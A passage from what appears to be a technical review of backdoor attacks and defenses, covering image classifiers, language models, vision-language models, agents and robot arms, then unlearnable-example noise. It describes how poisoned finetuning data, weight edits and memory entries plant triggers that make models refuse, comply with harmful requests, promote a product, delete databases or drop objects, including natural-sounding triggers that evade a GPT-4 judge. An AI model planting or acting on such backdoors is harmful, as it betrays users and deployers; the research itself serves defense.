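The model repaired with the real trigger is a less natural comparison. It was already trained to give triggered images their correct labels, which should make it harder to retrain. It is also safe only against that trigger, since Abad and colleagues found other patterns that still worked after the same kind of repair.

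Min and colleagues did not test NAD, ABL or RNP, so these figures are not direct evidence about those defenses. The best evidence that traces of a backdoor remain after NAD is still the neuron activity that Zhu, Liang and Wu measured.

Retuning requires changing the repaired model's parameters, which an attacker usually cannot do. It could happen if a user later finetunes the model on data that contains a few triggered images. Min and colleagues also built a version that changes only the inputs. A small network φ with parameters θ adds a perturbation of at most 16/255 to each image, and training adjusts θ to minimize the average of

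S(r(x), p(x + ε·φ(x))) + α·L(e(x + ε·φ(x)), y)

Here r(x), p and e are the outputs of the retuned model, the repaired model and the model repaired with the real trigger, respectively. S measures the difference between two outputs, L is the classification loss, y is the correct label, ε limits the perturbation and α is a weight. The first term makes the repaired model respond to perturbed images as the retuned model responds to the originals. Without the second term, the perturbations also fooled clean models, so they were partly ordinary adversarial noise.

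With both terms, adding the perturbation to triggered images raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average, while clean models stayed safe. The attacker needs a copy of the repaired model to train φ, but can then attack the deployed model just by sending it images. If the defender used a different repair than the attacker had prepared for, the average ASR was only 32.1%.

### Moving further away from the backdoored model

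To find out why relearning is so easy, Min and colleagues blended the parameters of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired model, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

They then measured the ASR for values of t between 0 and 1. Models repaired with the real trigger kept a low ASR until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. With the other repairs, the ASR already exceeded 20% when about half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. Min and colleagues conclude that the other repairs leave the model too close to the backdoored one, so a little training is enough to bring the backdoor back.

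Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), moves the repaired model further away. An existing method called BTI first reconstructs an approximate trigger, and the defender gives images with this trigger their correct labels. At each training step, PAM temporarily moves the current parameters W a distance ρ toward the backdoored model:

W′ = W + ρ·(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖₂

PAM computes the gradient at W′, where the backdoor is stronger, and uses it to update W. In the CIFAR-10 tests from the table, PAM left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.24%, which rose to 4.55% after retuning, while models repaired with BTI alone had ASRs of 69% to 100% after retuning. PAM reduced clean accuracy by about two points.

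Min and colleagues chose PAM's ρ separately for different attacks, which is a familiar weakness. For Blend, the ASR after retuning was 2.69% when ρ was 0.5 but 33.29% when it was 0.1. They suggest choosing ρ by watching clean accuracy, as others do with β and the pruning threshold. PAM also depends on BTI finding a useful approximation of the trigger, which it did for all the attacks they tested.

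### Ten triggers in one dataset

All these tests plant one backdoor at a time, but several attackers could poison the same public dataset. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, including Ma and Jiang, 2024) studies this case using ten known triggers. In a parallel attack, each trigger poisons its own share of the images. In a sequential attack, a model trains on data with one trigger, then continues training on data that also contains the next. A hybrid attack blends several triggers into the same image.

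They assigned target labels in three ways: all triggers shared one target class, each poisoned image got the label of the class after its true one, or the targets were random. These are the average attack success rates of parallel attacks on CIFAR-10 across four networks.

| Total poisoning rate | Images per trigger | One target | Next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
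| 1% | 50 | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

Ten backdoors can coexist in one model. When all triggers shared a single target, the Dynamic trigger had an ASR of 90.3% with just ten images. When each trigger had its own random target, BadNets and an adversarial version of its checkerboard reached only 51.6% and 41.8% at the highest poisoning rate, while the other triggers reached 89% or more. The network probably confuses these two similar patterns and splits its predictions between their targets.

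In sequential attacks, new triggers tended to overwrite old ones. The ASR of a one-pixel trigger fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after training with BadNets, and to 2.48% after training with Trojan. Training with one trigger could also restore another. The ASR of BadNets rose from 45% to 100% after the model learned Dynamic, which Li and colleagues attribute to similar pixel patterns. The hybrid trigger reached an ASR of at least 90%, but two of its parts were much weaker alone. The final ASR was 52.86% for the Nashville filter and 21.37% for WaNet.

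Li and colleagues then tested defenses against parallel attacks only. Four detectors, including Neural Cleanse and one based on RNP's unlearning step, recognized backdoored models well when all ten triggers shared one target. They did much worse with next-class or random targets, and none could identify the target labels. Neural Cleanse, for example, cannot single out one class when every class is a target. The RNP-based detector did best of the four. These results suggest that multiple targets hinder detection more than multiple triggers do.

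For removal, each method had 500 clean images. The table gives the average ASR over the ten triggers, calculated from the individual results because some of the paper's averages are off by up to two points. ABM is an earlier defense that uses interactions between triggers.

| Removal method | One target | Next class | Random targets | Clean accuracy, one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.4% | 87.8% | 94.0% |
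| Finetuning | 78.7% | 68.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| NAD | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 85.5% |
| ANP | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| ABM | 25.7% | 48.7% | 66.2% | 89.5% |

NAD did much better than finetuning here, unlike in BackdoorBench, but it lowered accuracy by six points more when there was one target. ANP was the best defense when the triggers shared a target, but it was almost useless when their targets were random. The paper has no matching test of one trigger with several targets, so its results cannot fully separate the effect of several triggers from that of several targets. However, NAD and RNP largely removed a single BadNets trigger with next-class labels in earlier tests, so having many triggers probably makes removal harder too.

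The introduction lists RNP among the methods that fail to remove these backdoors, but the paper reports no removal result for it. The discussion is more hopeful about RNP's main idea. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues applied unlearning, then finetuning, ANP or ABL, much as in *Expose Before You Defend*. They report ASRs of 3% or less with clean accuracy above 90%, but don't break the results down by trigger or target type. If these results hold for next-class and random targets, they would be far better than those of any single method in the table.

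## Backdoors in language models, vision-language models and agents

A backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label, but when a model writes text or controls a machine, an attacker can try to make it refuse to answer, give a harmful answer, promote a product or delete a database. Since 2024, Xingjun Ma, Yige Li and their collaborators have built a series of benchmarks for such attacks. The defenses they tested work well against some of these goals and hardly at all against others.

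### What the attacker wants and where the poison enters

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares eight backdoor attacks on language models. The attacks introduce backdoors at four different points. Yige Li, the first author, was by then at Singapore Management University, with coauthors there, at the University of Melbourne and at Fudan.

| Where the poison enters | What the attacker needs | Attacks tested |
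|---|---|---|
| Training data | The ability to add finetuning examples | BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, MTBA, CTBA |
| Weights | The model's parameters | BadEdit |
| Hidden states | Control of the model's internal activations while it runs | TA² |
| Prompt | The ability to alter worked examples in the prompt | BadChain |

The five data attacks differ mainly in their triggers. BadNets uses a nonsense word, VPI a phrase naming a topic, and Sleeper a date. MTBA puts one of these three triggers in each poisoned example, and CTBA puts all three in each. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists other stages where poisoning can occur, including pretraining and training on human feedback.

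How to interpret the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker's goal. In targeted refusal, the trigger makes the model reply with a fixed apology. An unmodified model almost never refuses an ordinary request this way, so nearly every such refusal comes from the backdoor. In jailbreaking, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. Some models often comply without a backdoor, so the ASR means little without the same model's compliance rate before poisoning.

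### Poisoning the finetuning data

For jailbreaking, Li and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 400 harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers, plus 400 that had no trigger and were paired with safe answers. Half of the finetuning data was poisoned, far more than in most image tests. Three of the attacks still had attack success rates between 81% and 86% with 100 poisoned examples.

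The table shows averages across the five data attacks, calculated from the individual results because the paper's printed average for refusal on Llama-2-7B is eight points too high. In sentiment steering, the trigger makes the model write positively or negatively about a topic.

| Model | Steering | Refusal | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, no trigger | Jailbreak, unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
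| Llama-2-7B | 33.2% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 34.0% | 21.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 57.2% | 90.1% | 89.8% | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.8% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 36.0% | 34.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.3% | 85.3% | 88.9% | 57.6% | 84.5% |

The trigger makes Llama-2-13B, otherwise a fairly safe model, usually comply with harmful requests. It increases Mistral's compliance very little, since the unmodified model already complied with 84.5% of harmful requests. Finetuning mainly made Mistral safer when the trigger was absent, presumably because half of the examples taught it to refuse.

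Steering was the least reliable goal. The date trigger had a steering ASR of only 5% to 13% on the four models. Li and colleagues suggest that a number is not distinctive enough for a large model to associate with the backdoor. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same trigger had an ASR of 93.33% for refusal on Llama-2-13B and at least 78.91% for jailbreaking on every model.

### Weights, hidden states and prompts

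BadEdit changes a model's parameters directly, using as few as 13 examples. On movie review sentences from SST-2, its attack success rate was 99.5% for GPT-2, 88.6% for Llama-2-7B and 60.7% for Llama-3-8B. The last figure is weak evidence that the backdoor worked, since the same model gave the target answer 48.1% of the time without the trigger. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models resist this attack better because they have more redundant parameters. But Llama-3-8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B, so something other than size must explain much of the difference between them.

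The TA² attack adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs. Under attack, Llama-2-13B produced harmful output 98.5% of the time when it chose between two given answers, but 25.4% of the time when it wrote freely, slightly below the 28.3% without the attack. Li and colleagues had to search for the right vector strength for each model and task, which makes the attack impractical.

In BadChain, the attacker adds a false reasoning step to worked examples in the prompt, and the model copies the step when the trigger appears. The attack requires no training. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama-2-7B gave exactly the attacker's answer 8.6% of the time, and Llama-3-70B did so 84.4% of the time. One reason for the gap is that the attacker's answer is 2.1 times the correct one, so a model has to solve the problem first. Without the attack, Llama-2-7B solved 21.2% of the problems and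 Llama-3-70B solved 88.5%. The TrojAI report notes that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors, which is true of BadChain but not of BadEdit.

### Refusals are easier to remove than jailbreaks

Li and colleagues tested seven defenses against the data attacks on Llama-2-7B. One defense used GPT-4 to detect prompts with triggers, but GPT-4 struggled to do this in the refusal task. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) after applying each of the other six defenses.

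| Defense | What it does | Refusal | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Finetuning | Trains on 100 clean examples | 37.99% | 83.82% |
| Quantization | Stores weights with only 4 bits | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Pruning | Sets half of the weights to zero | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Temperature search | Changes how randomly the model picks words | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CROW | Finetunes under small perturbations to keep the layers consistent | 4.66% | 85.62% |
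| CleanGen | Replaces output words that look suspicious | 0.09% | 42.22% |

The paper's defense table gives 96.14% for jailbreaking without a defense. This appears to be a copying error, because the five values behind it are identical to those for sentiment classification. The jailbreaking results elsewhere in the paper average 84.24%. Only CleanGen clearly helped when measured against that figure.

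CleanGen compares the probability the model gives each word it is about to write with the probability a reference model gives that word. A fixed apology in reply to a harmless question stands out in this comparison. Li and colleagues argue that jailbreak answers are harder to suppress because they all differ, so a defense has no single response to unlearn. They add that finetuning can weaken a model's safety training, which would make a jailbreak easier.

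Finetuning and pruning come from the image defenses. The pruning method, Wanda, removes the weights that matter least on Wikipedia text and was not designed against backdoors. It raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 7.66 to 11.93. Pruning also usually assumes that the backdoor has its own neurons, which is doubtful for a jailbreak because the backdoor may only have to switch off refusals in a model that can already write harmful answers.

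The temperature result overstates how well the defense works. Li and colleagues searched for the best temperature for each task and chose 3.0 for refusal, but a defender without the trigger could not run that search. Output at 3.0 is also very random. The reported perplexity is identical to the perplexity without a defense, so it was probably computed without the temperature change and doesn't show how much the higher temperature degrades normal answers.

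The benchmark does not test attention distillation, anti-backdoor learning or reconstructive neuron pruning, which Yige Li had developed for images. Anti-backdoor learning had already failed on pretrained language models, which learn the task before the backdoor.

### Triggers that read like ordinary text

Nonsense words are easy to notice as triggers, so *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model agent to choose ordinary phrases instead. The agent also writes the poisoned examples and discards any that look unnatural. Yige Li again led the work from Singapore Management University, with coauthors at Melbourne and Fudan.

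In one test, the phrase "fast food" makes the model recommend McDonald's. In another, the trigger makes it assert that McDonald's is a famous AI company. With 200 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples, the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B was 96.34% for the recommendation and 98.33% for the false claim. Four sets of handmade triggers had similar ASRs, between 94.74% and 100%.

The natural triggers were much harder to detect. A GPT-4 judge flagged almost all BadNets prompts and 40% to 70% of prompts from two subtler attacks, but only 5% to 8% of the agent's prompts. The attack also worked through OpenAI's finetuning service, where 200 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 99.85% on GPT-4o.

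The paper reports no control for the recommendation test. A model without a backdoor may well name McDonald's when someone asks about fast food, so part of the ASR could be normal behavior. The false-claim task doesn't have this problem. On that task, the agent's triggers were weaker on Qwen-2.5-7B, with an ASR of 43.73% from 100 poisoned examples. The paper says this beats two of the handmade attacks, but its table lists higher ASRs for both, 46.86% and 48.67%.

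The next table shows the results of backdoor removal on Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, "BadNets" means the version that puts the nonsense word at the start of the prompt.

| Defense | Recommendation, BadNets | Recommendation, AutoBackdoor | False claim, BadNets | False claim, AutoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.72% | 96.34% | 100% | 98.33% |
| Finetuning | 78.67% | 73.47% | 74.51% | 68.75% |
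| Pruning | 72.41% | 71.43% | 75.72% | 78.52% |
| CleanGen | 73.47% | 75.51% | 70.58% | 90.20% |
| CROW | 79.83% | 89.83% | 64.32% | 93.13% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agent's backdoors are harder to remove than handmade ones. That holds for CROW but not for finetuning, which worked slightly better on the agent's backdoors. The attacker's goal seems to matter more than the trigger. CleanGen almost eliminated forced refusals, but here every attack, including those with nonsense words, still had an ASR of at least 67%. A reference model would also be likely to mention McDonald's in an answer about fast food, so CleanGen has little to detect. Its failure on the false claim is harder to explain, since a clean reference model should assign that claim a very low probability.

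In the third test, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to review papers submitted to a machine learning conference and to recommend "strong accept" when the trigger appeared. Even with half the data poisoned, the ASR reached only 56%. They suspect that a short phrase has less influence in a very long input. Fudan's layerwise weight poisoning attack had the same weakness on long reviews.

### Models that read images and text

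A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction, so either can carry the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which lists Fudan first among its institutions, then Singapore Management University and Melbourne, tests 12 attacks on two such models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It covers five attack goals, including refusal and jailbreaking. In the third, malicious injection, the model answers normally and then adds the attacker's text. In concept substitution, it replaces one concept with another. In perceptual hijack, it describes a picture chosen by the attacker instead of the one it received.

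About 1% of the finetuning data was poisoned. Each cell gives the ASR for LLaVA and then for Qwen.

| Goal | Word | Small image patch | Pattern blended into the image | Word and patch together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% / 99.9% | 0% / 5.2% | 97.3% / 64.3% | 100% / 100% |
| Malicious injection | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 93.5% / 29.9% | 99.2% / 99.9% |
| Jailbreak | 99.7% / 100% | 32.3% / 37.2% | 95.4% / 69.0% | 99.9% / 99.6% |
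| Concept substitution | 73.0% / 77.5% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 70.2% / 36.3% | 77.5% / 38.8% |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.4% / 99.0% | 0.6% / 3.0% | 93.8% / 72.2% | 98.7% / 98.5% |

The patch's 32.3% for jailbreaking LLaVA is no success at all, because the unmodified model complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests.

Words were far more reliable triggers than patches. After training on the combined trigger, LLaVA always refused when given the word alone and never when given the patch alone. The gap depends partly on the poisoning rate, because a patch can work just as well as a word but needs more poisoned examples. At a 5% poisoning rate, the patch alone reached an ASR of 99.3% for refusal on LLaVA, with the same parts of the model finetuned.

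The benchmark covers no defenses, but its results suggest that checking only images would miss the more dangerous triggers. The filters for CLIP training data would need new tests here, since Huang and colleagues tested them on triggers in images.

### Agents that reuse their own output

An agent runs a language model in a loop. At each step t it may write a plan p, retrieve something from memory m, and receive a result o from a tool. It then adds all three to the context x, the text it reads at the next step:

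x_{t+1} = x_t ∪ {p_t, m_t, o_t}

Poison that enters at one stage can influence every later step. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) points out that attackers can target the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven existing attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web and drive. Yunhao Feng, the first author, lists affiliations with Fudan, Alibaba and the Hunan Institute of Advanced Technology. The attacker's goals included making an agent delete a database, buy the wrong item or stop a car suddenly. The table shows average attack success rates (ASRs) by model family and by the stage at which the attack enters.

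| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

Memory was the weakest point for every model family except DeepSeek, because the agent keeps reading the poisoned entries back into its context. The GPT figures are ordinary attack success rates. They do not measure how far a trigger spreads through the agent's steps, although the paper's abstract presents them as rates at which triggers "persist". They also exclude web browsing, where results were erratic. In that setting, one attack on Claude's planning succeeded 97.39% of the time, while the other five never worked.

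Feng and colleagues also report that agents often remain accurate under attack. For question answering, this cannot be right as described. The attacker's goal is a wrong answer, yet under one memory attack Gemini had an attack success rate of 81.61% and an accuracy of 87.10%, supposedly on the same runs. Either the two figures come from different runs or the success rate counts something other than wrong answers.

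Feng and colleagues tested a defense based on the idea behind CleanGen, which is to look for words with unusual probabilities. The attacker's words were slightly more probable than others on average, but the difference was small and inconsistent. An agent mixes harmful steps with normal reasoning and tool results, which makes the difference harder to detect. They recommend examining an agent's whole run instead, but did not build such a defense.

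### Robot arms

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TabVLA*, made one such model, OpenVLA, release a held object within 0.05 seconds of a trigger appearing. Visual triggers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time with as little as 0.31% of the data poisoned, but much less often when they appeared in a different place than in training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, compared this attack with others on three models. Both first authors, Zonghuan Xu and Jiayu Li, are at Fudan. *AttackVLA* measures success in three ways: the robot fails its task, the arm stays still, or the robot carries out a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. Task failure is the easiest to achieve, and its count includes the robot's ordinary failures. *BadVLA* (2025), an earlier attack from another group, succeeded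 almost every time by this measure. Making the robot carry out a chosen sequence is much harder, and the paper's own attack, BackdoorVLA, did so in 58.4% of simulated trials. On a real arm, BackdoorVLA succeeded in 50% of trials and TabVLA, which only had to stop the arm, in 20%.

*TabVLA* and *AttackVLA* report different results on which type of trigger works best. *TabVLA* found text triggers much less reliable than visual ones, especially when little of the data was poisoned. In *AttackVLA*, which poisoned 4% of the data, BackdoorVLA had an ASR of 66.68% with a text trigger alone, 46.21% with a visual trigger alone and 58.40% with both. The two papers used different poisoning rates, triggers and measures of success, so neither result establishes which type is better in general.

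Defenses did little against BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA, where its attack success rate (ASR) was 75.35%. Adding noise to the images or altering the text left the ASR at 75.63%, and screening instructions with a language model reduced it to 54.67%. Putting a protective sentence before each instruction cut the ASR to zero but also made the robot fail every normal task.

Attacks have since become more precise and more durable. *TrapVLA* (2026) trains the model to fail in four specific ways, such as closing the gripper too early or releasing an object in the wrong place. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) puts the backdoor in parts of the model that later finetuning barely changes, much as Fudan's layerwise attack did with text models.

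*TrustVLA* (2026) adapts an idea from image defenses, that a trigger occupies a small region but has a disproportionately large effect. It locates this region in the camera image and masks it before the model chooses an action. In the paper's example runs, the robot then completes its original task. Masking the image would not stop a trigger hidden in the instruction, which was the more effective kind of trigger in *AttackVLA*.

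## Unlearnable examples: error-minimizing noise

Data owners can also benefit from how easily networks learn triggers. Huang and colleagues designed error-minimizing noise so that a network trained on images protected with it would do no better than guessing on ordinary images.

### Computing the noise

The owner computes the noise with a surrogate model, here a ResNet-18, by solving

min over θ of the average of [ min over δᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ], with every pixel change at most ε

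Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, δᵢ its noise, f the surrogate with parameters θ, ℓ the cross-entropy loss and ε the perturbation budget. Both minimizations lower the same loss. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) compares this with adversarial training, where the inner step finds the noise that maximizes the loss and the network is trained to withstand it.

The algorithm alternates between the two minimizations. On CIFAR-10, it starts with a random surrogate and trains it for ten steps on images that carry the current noise. It then freezes the surrogate and updates every image's noise 20 times with

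x′ ← x′ − α·sign(∇ℓ)

where x′ is the noisy image, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels, and the step size α is a tenth of the budget. Each update ends by clipping any change that exceeds the budget. The cycle repeats until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy training images.

The surrogate gets only a few training steps per cycle because a fully trained one would already have a low loss on the unmodified images, leaving little for the noise to reduce. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took about 60% of the time needed to train a model normally.

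### Why a low loss leaves little to learn

Suppose a ten-class network, early in training, assigns a 25% probability to "bird" when shown a photograph of a bird. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class, and its gradient with respect to the network's "bird" score is p − 1. The figures below are illustrative.

| Version of the photograph | Probability of "bird" | Loss | Gradient for the "bird" score |
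|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.75 |
| With error-minimizing noise | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| With error-maximizing noise | 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 |

The gradients for the other nine scores add up to 0.75, 0.01 and 0.99. Each weight's update is the sum of all ten gradients, each multiplied by the weight's influence on that score. With error-minimizing noise, all ten gradients are close to zero, so the photograph barely changes the network.

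This argument has a gap, because the noise makes the loss small for the surrogate, but the eventual trainer starts with a different network. If that network has random weights, its loss on a protected image begins near ln 10, or 2.30, and it has to learn something before the loss can fall. The protection works only if the network learns the noise instead of the bird. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a ResNet-18's parameters moved during training. When the network started from random weights, its parameters moved very little on data with effective noise, which fits the idea that the gradient soon becomes very small.

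### The opposite kind of noise

Reversing the sign in the update gives error-maximizing noise, the usual adversarial noise. Huang and colleagues computed it in 20 steps for each image and found that networks still learned from the data. They concluded that only error-minimizing noise, of the types they compared, prevented learning when each image had its own pattern.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) overturned that conclusion within the year. It optimized the noise for 250 steps against a network already trained on clean data. A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting CIFAR-10 images reached 6.25% accuracy, compared with 19.85% for error-minimizing noise. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something systematically wrong.

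Fowl and colleagues explain that error-maximizing noise adds features of another class to an image, so a network trained on such images learns false associations, much as it would from mislabeled ones. When they relabeled the noisy images with the classes the original network predicted for them, new networks learned almost as well as from clean data. Error-minimizing noise, by contrast, is meant to leave the network with nothing to learn.

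Error-maximizing noise is less effective if training stops early, according to *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022). Huang and colleagues found that error-minimizing noise stayed effective throughout training.

### One pattern per image or one per class

Sample-wise noise is a separate pattern for each image. Class-wise noise is one pattern that the owner adds to every image of a class, so it takes less computation and is easy to apply to new photographs. Huang and colleagues built each class's pattern from 20% of the training images, in about a tenth of normal training time.

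Even random noise stops a network from learning if every image in a class has the same noise pattern. But the network learns something useful first, so someone training it can get around random noise by stopping at about the fifteenth epoch. Stopping early doesn't work against error-minimizing noise.

Class-wise noise is easier to expose. Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) that a trainer who has the original version of just one image can remove the noise from every image in that class.

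The trainer may not even need an original image to remove the noise. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on protected images. Its weights for each class closely resembled that class's noise, so the researchers removed the part of every image that lay along those weights. A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 89.98% accuracy, up from 14.49%. For sample-wise noise, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 24.56% to 65.17%.

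Different owners will also use different noise. Huang and colleagues computed two sets of class-wise noise and applied one at random to each image, which still kept accuracy down to 25.41%. Class-wise noise confined to a 16×16 patch at a random position kept accuracy down to 19.19%, but with an 8×8 patch it was 87.23%.

### Accuracy on four datasets

Huang and colleagues computed all the noise with a ResNet-18 and trained four kinds of network on fully protected data. Each cell gives two accuracies on clean test images, the first after training with sample-wise noise and the second after training with class-wise noise.

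| Network | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 35.91% / 23.44% | 29.00% / 16.93% | 17.71% / 7.13% | 11.38% / 2.30% |
| ResNet-18 | 8.22% / 9.05% | 19.93% / 16.42% | 14.81% / 3.95% | 12.20% / 2.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.66% / 8.94% | 18.89% / 13.45% | 12.19% / 3.80% | 11.12% / 2.70% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.25% / 9.10% | 20.25% / 14.71% | 13.71% / 4.75% | 15.44% / 3.28% |

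With clean training data, the same networks reached 95% to 96% on SVHN, 91% to 95% on CIFAR-10 and 68% to 75% on CIFAR-100. The noise transfers from the ResNet-18 to other networks, although it is somewhat less effective on VGG-11. But sample-wise noise often doesn't reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, which was the stated goal. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, it left accuracy between 12% and 18%.

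The two ImageNet results are not directly comparable. The sample-wise test used only a fifth of the training images to save time, and its clean accuracy was 49% to 64%, compared with 71% to 81% in the class-wise test. The noise budget for ImageNet was 16/255, twice that for the other datasets.

In the sample-wise tests, Huang and colleagues computed the noise on the whole training set, although the owner in their scenario does not have it. They addressed this with two transfer tests. In one, they made CIFAR-10's ship images unlearnable and added them to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. The network could not recognize ships by the end of training, but early on it had identified about 60% of them, so stopping training early would have recovered some of the information. In the other, they computed class-wise noise on ImageNet and matched its classes to CIFAR-10's by appearance, using the zebra pattern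 for horses and the ox pattern for deer. This reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to around 10%.

### Protecting only part of the data

The protection seems to vanish as soon as some of the training data is clean. Huang and colleagues protected different shares of CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-18 on each mixture, and compared it with one trained on the clean images alone.

| Share protected | Clean images only | Clean and sample-wise protected | Clean and class-wise protected |
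|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |
| 100% | | 19.93% | 16.42% |

The accuracy comes mostly from the clean images. When 80% of the data was protected, adding the 40,000 protected images to the clean ones raised accuracy by less than three points. Without the protection, the same images would have raised it by more than ten points, to 94.95%. So the network still learned something from the protected images, though it is unclear how much. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test at 80%, the gain was only 0.3 points.

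Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, offer an explanation based on gradients. If the average gradient on protected images is perpendicular to the average gradient on clean ones, a small training step changes the loss on clean images by

−η·(1 − r)·‖∇L_c‖²

where η is the learning rate, r the protected share and ∇L_c the gradient on the clean images. The protected images drop out of the formula except that they take up part of each step. They neither teach the network anything about clean images nor disturb what it learns from the others. Liu and colleagues report that the gradients are nearly perpendicular for their own noise, which they compute with a linear classifier.

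An owner who wants to ruin someone else's model must therefore protect nearly all of its training data. Hiding one class is much easier. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) added error-minimizing noise only to CIFAR-10's airplane images. Accuracy on airplanes fell from 95.9% to 2.2%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 95%. To hide themselves in the same way, a person would have to protect every photograph of themselves that a trainer might collect, which is difficult if their older pictures are already online.

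### A test on faces

Huang and colleagues tried this with WebFace, a dataset of 10,575 people. They chose 50 people at random to protect, and computed the noise with a ResNet-18 and photographs of 100 other people from CelebA. They then replaced the 50 people's training photographs with protected versions, left everyone else's unchanged, and trained an Inception-ResNet to name the person in a picture. On clean test photographs, the model recognized the protected people 16% of the time and the others 86% of the time. In the same setting, the error-maximizing noise from Fowl and colleagues reduced recognition of the protected people to 8%.

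The network could still verify the protected people, that is, judge whether two photographs showed the same person. It does this by comparing the features it extracts from each photograph, and it had learned from the 10,525 unprotected people how to extract good features. Verification was somewhat worse for protected people but still good. It failed only when Huang and colleagues protected the entire dataset, when the AUROC on a separate set of face pairs fell from 99.75% to 53.21%.

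This limits the method's practical value more than one would infer from the 16%. A face search service can compare a new photograph with stored ones without training on that person's pictures, so adding noise to them cannot stop the service from learning good features from other data.

### Augmentation and adversarial training

The tests above already included ordinary cropping, flipping and rotation. Huang and colleagues also tried four stronger forms of augmentation on fully protected CIFAR-10.

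| Augmentation | Accuracy with sample-wise noise | Accuracy with class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout (blanks out a square) | 19.30% | 14.62% |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 22.40% | 16.19% |
| Fast AutoAugment (varies contrast, brightness, sharpness and rotation) | 42.70% | 22.89% |
| Mixup (blends two images and their labels) | 58.51% | 17.63% |

They call the noise fairly robust to augmentation, which is true of class-wise noise but overstated for sample-wise noise. Converting the training images to grayscale is simpler and does more damage. When Liu and colleagues did this, accuracy with error-minimizing noise was 89.15%, slightly above the 88.84% for clean grayscale images, so much of the protection must depend on color.

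Adversarial training brought accuracy back to about 85%. Huang and colleagues point out that this is still ten points below normal training on clean data. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data, so the noise doesn't cause most of that gap. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 87.16% accuracy on clean data, 85.64% with sample-wise noise and 85.56% with class-wise noise, so the noise lowered accuracy by less than two points.

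Raising the noise to 24/255, three times the normal budget, only reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained models to 79%. Fu and colleagues explain that adversarial training keeps adding noise that raises the loss, which undoes the reduction from the owner's noise.

### Noise that a linear model can classify

Huang and colleagues had explained the two forms of noise differently. Class-wise noise correlates with the label, so the network learns the noise. They saw no such explicit correlation in sample-wise noise, where every pattern is different. There, they argued, the network ignores images with a low loss.

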